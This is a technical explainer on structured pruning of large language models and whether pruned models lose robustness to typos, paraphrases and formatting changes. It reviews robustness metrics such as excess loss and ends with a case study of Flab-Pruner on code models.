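# Structured pruning of large language models and robustness to perturbed input

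## Background: how a language model is pruned and how its input gets perturbed

Structured pruning makes a trained language model smaller by removing whole parts of its network, such as layers, attention heads or neurons. Developers use it to make a model run faster and take up less memory, but it usually reduces accuracy. Robustness to perturbed input is how well a model keeps working when its input contains typos, odd spacing or unusual wording. A practical question is whether the pruned model handles such input worse than the original did.

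### Layers and the hidden state

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the token's first hidden state. Every layer then computes something from the hidden states and adds the result to them. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) gives the step as

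$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$ and $f_l$ is the computation inside that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so deleting $f_l$ leaves the hidden state unchanged, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right shape. A transformer with missing layers therefore still runs, though it may perform poorly.

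Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using several heads that work in parallel. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, using many neurons. The largest model in *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's technical report on its family of pruned models, has 14 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), 40 layers and a hidden state of 5,120 numbers per token. Each layer has 32 attention heads and 16,384 feed-forward neurons.

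### What pruning removes

Depth pruning removes whole layers, or whole blocks within them. Width pruning keeps the number of layers the same but makes them narrower by removing attention heads, feed-forward neurons or entries of the hidden state. Minitron, a pruning recipe that several recent model developers have followed, can do all of this. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on the compression of a Polish model, lists the number of layers, the hidden size, the heads and the feed-forward neurons as four separate things to cut. Shrinking the hidden state affects the most of the model, because all layers share it and an entry has to be removed from every one of them.

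Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero if they seem unimportant. It can preserve quality well even when it zeroes a large share of the weights. But the matrices keep their original dimensions, and an ordinary processor takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Goel, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization*, note that gaining speed from these scattered zeros often requires specialised hardware. A compromise, which *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) describes as semi-structured pruning, keeps exactly N non-zero weights in every group of M, a regular pattern that some chips can exploit. Structured pruning needs no special hardware because it leaves a smaller model of the ordinary kind, with fewer numbers to store and fewer multiplications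 to do.

Depth pruning tends to save more time than width pruning because layers run one after another, so removing layers leaves fewer steps. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, ran steadily faster as layers were removed, while width pruning gave only limited gains in speed. The evidence on quality is mixed. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that, without retraining, LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, kept 90.87% of its performance after a 15% cut in width but 72.22% after a comparable cut in depth. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, however, models pruned with its layer-removal method predicted text better than models of the same sizes pruned with three width-pruning methods.

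### The usual pipeline

Pruning normally begins with developers running a small set of texts, called calibration data, through the dense model, which is the original model before any cuts. For *UltraBERT* (2026), a family of text encoders, the developers packed 2,000 documents from the pre-training mixture into 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about a million tokens in total. For comparison, the Ministral models trained on one to three trillion tokens.

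The developers use these runs to compute an importance score for each component. Some scores use only the size of the activations, the numbers that flow through the network, while others measure how much the model's output changes when a component is missing. All of these scores describe only the component's role on the calibration texts. Goel and colleagues list bias from calibration data among the recurring failures of existing methods, along with uneven performance on tasks unlike the calibration text. A component that matters mainly for misspelled words would probably score low on texts with few misspellings, though this is so far only an inference.

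Next, the developers remove the components with the lowest scores, in one cut or several, until the model reaches its target size. Mistral AI cut a model from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, and retrained it after each cut.

This retraining, called recovery training, is the optional last step. It often uses distillation, in which the pruned model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. Goel and colleagues used ShortGPT, a depth-pruning method, to remove about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. On average, the pruned model kept 57.5% of the dense model's performance without recovery training and 88.5% with it.

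Recovery after pruning has limits, even on clean tests. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public Minitron model that had lost half its layers and then gone through distillation on roughly 94 billion tokens. It still solved only 23.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, which is about half the original model's score. Recovery can also be uneven. The smallest Ministral base model scores 70.7 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 81.0 for its 24-billion-parameter parent. The gap is wider on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it scores 59.2 and its parent scores 79.3. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence about a different ability, which could well include reading damaged text.

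### What a typo does to the input

Before a model processes any text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, while rarer strings are split into several. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "doctor". Llama-3.2's tokenizer keeps the word whole but splits the misspelling "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the misspelling into "doct" and "ro". A human reader barely notices the typo, but Llama-3.2 starts from three vectors instead of the one it learned for "doctor", and none of the three has much to do with medicine. The model can recover the word only in its layers, using the pieces and their context.

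Splitting a word into several tokens can hurt a model's performance even when the word is spelled correctly. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs where every word is a single token.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the damage comes from splitting words into smaller tokens. They gave models GSM8K problems with every character as its own token and no letter changed. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba, fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, which suggests that large models can assemble words from letters fairly well. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

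A typo also changes or destroys information, apart from any effect on how a word is split into tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of the 14 models they tested answered incorrectly, although both spellings are single tokens and neither was split.

### Families of perturbation

Researchers use the word perturbation for any change made to an input in order to test a model. Four broad families cover most of the work:

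- Character edits swap, drop, double or replace letters. Stray spaces inside words and words run together belong here too.
- Word substitutions exchange a word for a synonym or a similar word. A related test deletes small function words such as "the" and "of".
- Paraphrases reword a whole sentence, in vocabulary, in syntax or in both.
- Formatting changes leave the words alone and alter what surrounds them, for example with extra quotation marks, line breaks or a new order of answer options.

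Most of these tests assume that altering a question leaves its correct answer the same, and that assumption needs checking. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 2,400 altered questions of the riskiest types, and it found five that had lost something essential. Those five depended on phrases like "greater than", where a small edit can change the logic. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and mostly agreed with the model's judgements.

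### Unpruned models still lose accuracy

Brittlebench is also the broadest recent measurement of how much such changes reduce accuracy. Romanou and colleagues perturbed the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Both companies have since released successors. The table gives clean accuracy in percent and the loss in percentage points under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts included no worked examples.

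| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos, spacing, dropped words | Padding around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

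Surface changes to the wording lower every model's accuracy. Typos lowered GPT-5's accuracy the most, from 74.0% to 64.7%, and deleting function words lowered it nearly as much. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most accuracy (6.5 points) when runs of extra spaces were inserted at random, and a little over four points each from typos and missing function words.

The largest single losses in the table come from adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt. The commercial models' scores hardly change, but Llama 3.1 8B drops from 43.5% to 21.9%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so part of the loss probably comes from answers in a format that the scoring program could not read.

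Paraphrasing mostly has a mild effect, except on GPT-5. Human paraphrases could be harder, though, because GPT-4o wrote the ones tested, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may tidy up a question while rewording it.

Step-by-step reasoning helps only a little. On the most damaging word-level changes, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. When a model has to write something longer, errors in the prompt can carry over into the output. Qwen3-32B solved 37.2% of the programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark from clean prompts but 0.9% after word-level changes, largely because it copied the broken words into its code.

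By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people produce. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and tested twelve open models of up to 14 billion parameters. One of the questions with typos starts "Which ov thr following fallacies happens". On MMLU, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 68.7% on clean text to 65.9% with typos in 10% of the words, 62.0% at 30% and 58.1% at 50%. Doubled letters harmed most models less than typos did. Results on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, showed no clear pattern, perhaps because these models do poorly on it even without typos.

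LANTERN reports a result directly relevant to pruning, which is that models with similar clean scores can differ in their robustness to typos. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini score 68.0% and 68.7% on clean MMLU. With typos in half the words, the Llama model loses 7.1 points and the Phi model loses 10.6.

Model size does not reliably predict robustness either. Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between the two. Altıntaş and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters, which lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their clean accuracy, respectively, when the input was perturbed. The largest model's advantage was modest, and much smaller than the gap Zhuo and colleagues saw when they changed only the tokenization. All of these comparisons are between models trained at their final size. Pruning removes parts that a model has already learned to use, so a pruned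 model may behave differently from one that was small from the start.

Even so, developers of pruned models usually report clean scores. Goel and colleagues assembled 18 tasks, ranging from medical questions to ethics, because narrow test suites can hide damage, but none of the tasks consists of misspelled or reworded copies of another. The results in *Ministral 3* also come from standard benchmarks. Users type quickly, misspell words and paste in text with broken formatting. Does a model that keeps most of its clean accuracy after pruning also keep its ability to handle such input?

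## What it means for a pruned model to stay robust

Research on pruning uses "robust" in several senses, and a model can be robust in one sense and fragile in another. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats robustness as a collection of related abilities that can conflict. A model needs two of these abilities to handle perturbed text. It should keep its answer when a change preserves the meaning, and change its answer when the meaning changes.

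### Invariance and discrimination

Let $x$ be an input and $x'$ a perturbed copy of it. Write $f$ for the model's answer and $A$ for the correct answer. The two properties are then:

- Invariance: if $A(x') = A(x)$, then $f(x') = f(x)$.
- Discrimination: if $A(x') \neq A(x)$, then $f(x') \neq f(x)$.

Invariance and discrimination both come in degrees, so researchers report how often a model meets each condition. Neither definition requires the model to be right. A model can be perfectly invariant by answering "B" to every question, or discriminate perfectly by changing its answer whenever the input changes. Kodavali and Singh avoid this problem for multiple-choice questions by defining a robust model as one that keeps picking the right option.

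Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the two properties into routine software tests. Their invariance tests make a harmless change, such as swapping two neighbouring letters ("thanks" becomes "thakns"), and check that the prediction stays the same. Their directional tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the sentiment score more positive. Google's and Amazon's commercial sentiment systems had similar failure rates on the swapped letters, 10.2% and 10.4%, but on the added insults Google's system failed 34.6% of the time and Amazon's 5.0%. A system's result on typos therefore did not show how well it handled a change in meaning.

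Training a model to ignore small changes to its input can make it worse at noticing changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied classifiers of handwritten digits. A common defence trains a classifier to keep its answer under every change to the pixels up to a fixed size, but a change of that size can turn a 3 into a 5. One classifier was proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of the test images under any permitted change. When Tramèr and colleagues made permitted changes designed to alter which digit people saw, the classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated search and 12% of those altered by hand. They also proved that finding a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs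 with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The number of edits made to a text does not show whether its meaning has changed. Swapping two neighbouring letters in "thanks" leaves the meaning clear, but the same kind of edit can turn "casual" into "causal".

Language models can also ignore changes that should alter their output. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six commercial models 50 programming problems and altered the wording in up to ten steps. In one series they swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", and ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem. If a program still passed, the model had ignored the change. Only 54% of the programs failed, and some of those were probably faulty for other reasons, since the models missed 8–15% of the problems even with the original wording. In another series they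 deleted words. After they had removed what they reported as 90% of the prompt, 85% of the programs still passed. When they replaced the name of the function to be written with a neutral one, the median pass rate fell to 65%, so the models were apparently recognising well-known problems from the function name. High accuracy on damaged text can therefore come from recalling a known problem as well as from using the words that remain.

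### Typo or new meaning?

For some perturbed sentences, it is unclear whether a robust model should keep its answer or change it. *PIP* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents "The child looks nappy" (from "happy") and "The meeting will start alter" (from "later") as sentences with a changed meaning. But "alter" comes from swapping two neighbouring letters, the same edit that Ribeiro and colleagues use to test invariance. A model that answers as before is correct if "alter" is a typo, but has failed to discriminate if the word carries a new meaning. No model can satisfy both demands on the same sentence.

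Research on human reading offers a way to decide. A reader who knows that text contains errors can weigh how likely the writer was to intend a sentence against how likely that sentence was to come out as the one on the page. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the rule as

$$P(S_i \mid S_p) \propto P(S_p \mid S_i)\, P(S_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the intended sentence and $S_p$ the perceived one. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose people mean "start later" a million times as often as they mean "start alter", which is not even grammatical. Suppose also that they mistype "later" as "alter" once in 10,000 times. The odds then favour a typo by 100 to 1, and a good model should read through it.

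"Nappy" is harder to judge because it could be meant literally, as it is both the British word for a diaper and an adjective for tightly coiled hair. But "happy" is the better guess unless the surrounding text is about hair, since H and N are neighbours on the keyboard and children look happy far more often.

A dictionary cannot flag either word, because both exist. Specialists in spelling correction call such slips real-word errors. According to *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, researchers correct them mainly by using how probable the intended text is, while those who correct non-words such as "thakns" rely mainly on how people mistype. Recovering the intended word from "alter" therefore depends on a general ability to estimate which sentences are likely. Pruning could weaken that ability without affecting anything specific to typos.

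People make this kind of correction all the time, and *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* reports that their corrections closely follow the errors that speakers and writers make. Many readers take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. As *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* explains, researchers still disagree about whether this misreading happens during comprehension or only afterwards, when people answer a question about the sentence. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found a similar pattern in the ChatGPT of the time, which gave the non-literal reading for 92% of implausible sentences of this form.

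The right response also depends on the task. Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. By that standard, "The meeting will start alter" is harmless if the question is what will start. It is less clearly harmless if the question is whether the meeting has been delayed, and a proofreading tool has to detect the odd word in any case. A misspelling can change a model's hidden states without changing its answer, so different hidden states for two strings are not evidence that the answers differ, or that they should.

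### The worst case

Random typos test how a model copes on average. Worst-case robustness is a stricter standard, under which an opponent picks the most harmful edit for each input. If $C$ is the set of permitted edits and $y$ the correct answer, the worst-case error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in C} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the answer is wrong, so a question counts as failed if even one permitted edit breaks it. Worst-case accuracy can therefore be far below average accuracy. For example, suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test correctly, but each of ten misspelled versions of the test causes it to miss a different five questions. Its average accuracy on the misspelled tests is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is 50%.

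Automated searches for edits that fool a model often find ones that change the text's meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to standard language tests and asked people to label the results. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the altered examples. The rest had a new meaning or confused people too, so a model that changed its answer on them may have read them correctly. After the researchers filtered out these examples, the average score of ELECTRA, a text encoder from 2020, still fell from 93.2 to 41.7.

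An attack works best on the model it was built against, which also complicates comparing a dense model with its pruned version. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for small changes to an instruction that would worsen a model's answers to a whole set of questions. Their strongest word-replacement attack cut performance by 33% on average. The altered instructions did much less damage, and less consistently, on other models. Zhu and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have looked robust partly because they tested it with instructions built to fool ChatGPT. Attacks built against a dense model would probably also make the pruned version look more robust than it is, so a fair worst-case comparison needs a separate search for each model.

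### When the model changes instead of the text

Some papers on "robust pruning" never perturb the input. In *MoreauPruner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask whether a pruning method gives a similar result when the dense model's weights change slightly. Their example is a switch between bfloat16 and float16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. The switch hardly affects the dense model's output. But many importance scores use gradients, which describe how the model's loss responds to small changes in each weight, and these can be very sensitive to rounding.

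In one test, LLaMA-7B was pruned with LLM-Pruner, a gradient-based method, starting from either bfloat16 or float16 weights. With 20% of the channels removed, perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, was 202.86 for bfloat16 and 210.12 for float16. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

Their remedy is to compute the gradient on a smoothed version of the loss $g$, called its Moreau envelope:

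$$g^{\rho}(w) = \inf_{v}\left[\, g(v) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert v - w\rVert^2 \right]$$

For weights $w$, this is the minimum over weights $v$ of the loss at $v$ plus a penalty that grows with the distance from $w$. The constant $\rho$ controls the strength of the penalty. Further smoothing with random noise limits how much a small change in $w$ can change the gradient. With this score, the two perplexities were 176.24 and 174.19.

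The instability is real, but it affects perplexity much less than pruning itself does. Removing the channels raised perplexity to about nine times the dense model's 22.14, while the choice of format changed it by less than 4%. At 5% and 10% pruning, there was almost no gap between formats. These results don't measure the effect of typos, because both the calibration sentences and the test texts were clean.

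Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, use "robust" more loosely. "Model hemorrhage" is their term for the decline that can follow pruning, quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) and other modifications. Their definition includes greater sensitivity to input noise, but when they call a model robust to compression, they mean that it keeps its scores on clean text. For example, they describe Llama-2-70B as robust because it stays accurate on MMLU after losing 40% of its layers. They also found that structured pruning leads to collapse at around 50% sparsity, even with retraining, which is a useful warning about how far to prune, although they tested this only on clean text.

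### Measuring the loss

Even with a settled definition of robustness, whether a pruned model counts as robust can depend on the measure used. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, in a clean and a perturbed version. The dense model gets 80 right on the clean version and 70 on the perturbed one, while the pruned model gets 65 and 55.

| Measure | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 65% |
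| Perturbed accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Drop in above-chance score | 18% | 25% |
| Above-chance score retained | 82% | 75% |

Perturbed accuracy is the most practical measure for someone choosing a model for messy text, and models can rank differently on it than on clean accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. But perturbed accuracy combines the effect of the typos with any other damage from pruning.

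The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, and the two models are equally robust by this measure. Zhu and colleagues prefer the relative drop, which divides that difference by clean accuracy, because absolute drops can mislead when models start from different scores. The pruned model is somewhat less robust when measured by relative drop.

The above-chance measure allows for guessing by subtracting 25 from each score:

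$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{perturbed accuracy} - 25}{\text{clean accuracy} - 25}$$

With chance accuracy subtracted, the dense model retains 45 of 55 points on the perturbed test and the pruned model retains 30 of 40, which widens the gap between the fractions they retain. The subtraction makes sense if a model either can answer a question or picks an option at random. Under that assumption, the dense model can answer 73% of the questions on the clean test and 60% on the perturbed one, while the pruned model drops from 53% to 40%.

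The pruned model looks more robust, however, when measured by the relative increase in errors. Its errors rise by 29%, from 35 to 45, while the dense model's rise by 50%, from 20 to 30.

All of these figures come from total scores, which combine the correct answers a model loses under perturbation with those it gains. Measuring the share of originally correct answers that stay correct requires results for each question. The dense model's fall from 80 to 70 could mean that it lost ten correct answers and gained none, so 87.5% stayed correct, or that it lost 20 and gained ten, so only 75% did. If the pruned model lost 12 and gained two, 82% of its originally correct answers stayed correct, which is higher than the dense model's share in the second case but lower than in the first.

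Such reversals can be very common. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that writing numbers in a different format flipped 63.1% of the results of Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, although the meaning stayed the same. Romanou and colleagues summarise reversals across many versions of each question by splitting the variance of a model's right and wrong answers, $Y$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

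The first term comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second from changes between versions of the same question. If a model answers a share $q$ of a question's versions correctly, that question contributes to the second term in proportion to $q(1-q)$. For some models, the second term made up as much as half of the total. This share is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because each version was run only once and the effect could not be separated from randomness in the model's output.

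All the measures so far test invariance. Testing discrimination requires a second set of questions, edited so that the correct answer changes, and a count of how often the model switches to the new correct answer. Without that set, a pruned model that has become less sensitive to detail could appear robust.

### The floor near chance

Judged by the absolute drop in accuracy on perturbed text, a badly damaged pruned model can look far more robust than the dense model, because its accuracy on clean text is already close to guessing. In the MoreauPruner experiments of Wang and colleagues, removing the fifth of LLaMA-7B with the smallest weights cut its accuracy from 41.4% to 28.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 42.4% to 29.8% on OpenBookQA, a similar set. Nearly all of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If typos reduced the pruned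 model to guessing, its ARC-Challenge accuracy would fall by about four points, while the dense model's could fall by 16.

This is the floor effect, and it also distorts the question-by-question measures. If pruning leaves the model unable to answer a question, the model gets every version wrong, so the question adds nothing to $V_{\text{prompt}}$ and looks stable.

Subtracting chance helps only when the score is well above chance. The pruned model is 4.8 points above chance on OpenBookQA, and the sampling error of a score on 500 questions is about two points, so the share retained would be mostly noise. The subtraction also fails when unreadable answers push a score below the 25% expected from chance, as probably happened to Llama 3.1 8B in Brittlebench. It is safer to compare models whose clean scores are well above chance, or to use tasks such as GSM8K, where the model writes out a number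 and guessing almost never works.

### Excess loss

In the invented example, the pruned model is 15 points behind the dense model on perturbed questions. That alone is no sign of eroded robustness, because it is also 15 points behind on clean ones. A model that has forgotten some facts will fail questions about them with or without typos, however well it reads misspelled words. A claim that pruning eroded robustness therefore needs excess loss, the part of the loss on perturbed input that goes beyond the loss on clean input. With $D$ for the dense model's accuracy and $P$ for the pruned model's,

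$$\text{excess loss} = (D_{\text{pert}} - P_{\text{pert}}) - (D_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{clean}})$$

Here the excess loss is 15 − 15 = 0. If the pruned model had scored 45 on the perturbed questions, it would have been ten points. The excess loss also equals the pruned model's absolute drop minus the dense model's, so calculating it requires all four scores. A paper that reports only a pruned model's performance on typos, or only clean scores, doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

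Excess loss also depends on the scale. In the example, it is zero when measured in points. But the pruned model keeps 73% of the dense model's above-chance score on clean questions and 67% on perturbed ones, so the excess loss is modest on the above-chance scale. That scale is better justified for multiple-choice tests, provided that both models score well above chance. A result that holds on both scales is more convincing than one that holds on only one.

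Detecting a small excess loss also requires a large test, because the sampling errors in all four scores contribute to the error in the excess. With 1,000 questions and scores like those in the example, the standard error of the excess loss is about three points if the four scores are independent. Using the same questions for both models and both versions usually reduces it, but an excess of two or three points on a single test of that size could still easily be due to chance.

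## Measurements on large language models: does pruning cost more on perturbed input than on clean?

Studies of pruned large language models rarely report all four scores needed to calculate excess loss. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Less is More*, a study of code-writing models. They describe a structured pruning method called Flab-Pruner and test the pruned models on both original and altered programming problems. They pruned Alibaba's CodeQwen-1.5 and two variants of it, NxCode and CodeSlerp, from 7.3 billion parameters each to 5.7 billion, a cut of 22%.

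### What Flab-Pruner removes

Yang and colleagues rate a possible cut by how much it changes the probabilities that the model gives to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the dense model's probabilities and the pruned model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{y \in V} P(y \mid X; \theta_o)\, \log \frac{P(y \mid X; \theta_o)}{P(y \mid X; \theta_p)}$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $y$ runs over every token in the vocabulary $V$, and $\theta_o$ and $\theta_p$ are the weights of the original (dense) model and the pruned model. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It grows quickly when the pruned model gives a low probability to a token that the dense model gives a high probability. For example, if the dense model gives the token "return" a probability of 90% and we treat all other tokens as one, a pruned model that gives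 "return" 80% has a divergence of about 0.04, while one that gives it 30% has a divergence of about 0.79.

The pruning has three steps:

1. Vocabulary. Yang and colleagues run the tokenizer over a collection of code and delete every token that never occurs in it. This cuts the vocabulary from 92,416 tokens to 17,176.
2. Layers. They keep only the calibration problems that the dense model solves. They then take out each layer in turn, measure the divergence, and permanently remove the layer whose absence changes the output least. They repeat this until four layers are gone.
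3. Neurons. They remove 256 feed-forward neurons from each layer without scoring neurons one by one. They try a few simple rules, such as keeping the first neurons in the list or a random selection, and use the rule that leaves the model most similar to the original.

About half of the memory that Flab-Pruner saves comes from the vocabulary, so the cut to the layers themselves is smaller than one might expect from the 22% figure. The smaller vocabulary might itself affect robustness, because a misspelled or rare English word is less likely to match a token in a vocabulary chosen for code and so probably breaks into more pieces. Removing only the vocabulary entries left CodeQwen's score on clean problems unchanged, but Yang and colleagues did not test that step separately on perturbed problems. They also did not use perturbed text to choose the layers, so any robustness that remains is a by-product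 of matching the dense model on clean prompts.

### Scores on altered programming problems

The clean benchmark is HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, each giving a function's name and a description of what it should do. A model solves a problem if its code passes the tests. Pruning lowered CodeQwen's score from 77.44% to 75.00%, or from 127 problems to 123. Elsewhere the same paper reports the pruned model's score as 74.39% and as 76.22%, so the clean loss is uncertain by one or two problems.

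For the perturbed versions, Yang and colleagues drew on earlier work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, had collected more than 30 ways to alter a programming prompt without changing the task. They fall into four families:

- Function names: a new naming style, such as "findCharLong" for "find_char_long", or a misspelling such as "finf_char_long".
- Descriptions: typos ("Wrihe a function"), synonyms, changes of tense, or a translation into German and back.
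- Formatting: extra blank lines, tabs in place of spaces, or a long line split in two.
- Syntax: code rewritten to do the same thing, for example with a "while" loop in place of a "for" loop, or with added lines that never run.

Five people compared a sample of the altered prompts with the originals. For 90% of the pairs, a majority judged the meaning to be exactly the same. The table shows the percentage of problems CodeQwen solved.

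| Test | Dense | Pruned | Pruned, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean HumanEval | 77.44 | 75.00 | 78.05 |
| Function names | 75.61 | 75.00 | 77.44 |
| Descriptions | 64.63 | 60.98 | 65.85 |
| Formatting | 85.98 | 78.66 | 82.32 |
| Syntax | 86.59 | 77.44 | 81.10 |

The pruned model scores 7.3 points below the dense model on altered formatting and 9.2 points below it on altered syntax, compared with 2.4 points on clean HumanEval. The apparent excess loss of five to seven points may not reflect a real loss of robustness, because the dense model scores about nine points higher on these perturbed prompts than on clean ones, and damaged prompts should not make a task easier.

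The explanation lies in how ReCode builds its prompts. Formatting and syntax changes need code to act on, so Wang and colleagues add the first half of a correct solution to the prompt and alter that. In their tests, CodeGen-16B, a code model from 2022, solved 30.5% of the ordinary HumanEval problems and 54.9% of the half-written ones before any perturbation. They therefore compare formatting and syntax results with scores on unperturbed half-written functions. The Flab-Pruner results don't include those scores, so they can't be used to calculate excess loss for these two families.

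The gap could come from the alterations, or the pruned model could be worse at continuing someone else's code. Another test on unperturbed input supports the second explanation. When Yang and colleagues asked the models to predict the output of finished code, the pruned CodeQwen lost 5.4 points on one set of problems and 6.9 on another. Pruning evidently harmed the ability to follow existing code more than the ability to write new code from a description.

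### The excess loss that can be calculated

Function names and descriptions don't have this problem. ReCode alters them in ordinary HumanEval prompts, so the clean HumanEval score is the right baseline. The losses below are in percentage points and were measured before recovery training.

| Model | Loss on clean prompts | Loss with altered names | Excess | Loss with altered descriptions | Excess |
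|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen | 2.4 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| NxCode | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| CodeSlerp | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

Altering function names lowers the pruned models' scores no more than the dense models'. Altering descriptions, a family of changes that includes ordinary typos and rewording, lowers the scores of all three pruned models slightly more. The drop is also larger relative to clean scores, since the dense models keep about 83% of theirs on altered descriptions and the pruned models keep 80–81%.

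This evidence is weak, however, because an excess of 1.2 points is only two problems out of 164, and 1.8 points is three. The standard error could be as much as about seven points, and even half that would be consistent with an excess loss of eight points or with none. The excess also depends on which clean score is used. CodeQwen's excess on descriptions is 0.6 points if its pruned score was 74.39% and 2.4 if it was 76.22%. The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, since two of them are variants of the third and all three were tested on the same problems.

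HumanEval may also be too familiar to be a sensitive test. Ismailov and Asanova's experiments with deleted words suggested that a model can solve a well-known problem from a few clues. If CodeQwen recalls some of these problems, a typo in the description would do little harm before or after pruning.

These results do not show that the output-based criterion protects robustness better than other criteria. Yang and colleagues also pruned the same models by about 20% with five other structured methods, but tested those pruned models only on clean problems. CodeQwen pruned with ShortGPT scored 42.68% on HumanEval, the best result among the five, while two methods left a model that solved nothing. The ShortGPT model scored high enough that testing it on altered descriptions would have given a useful comparison.

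### After recovery training

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on a new collection of programming exercises, using the dense model's own solution as the training target where it passed the tests. Clean HumanEval scores rose to 78.05% for CodeQwen, 81.71% for NxCode and 78.66% for CodeSlerp, all above the dense models' 77.44%.

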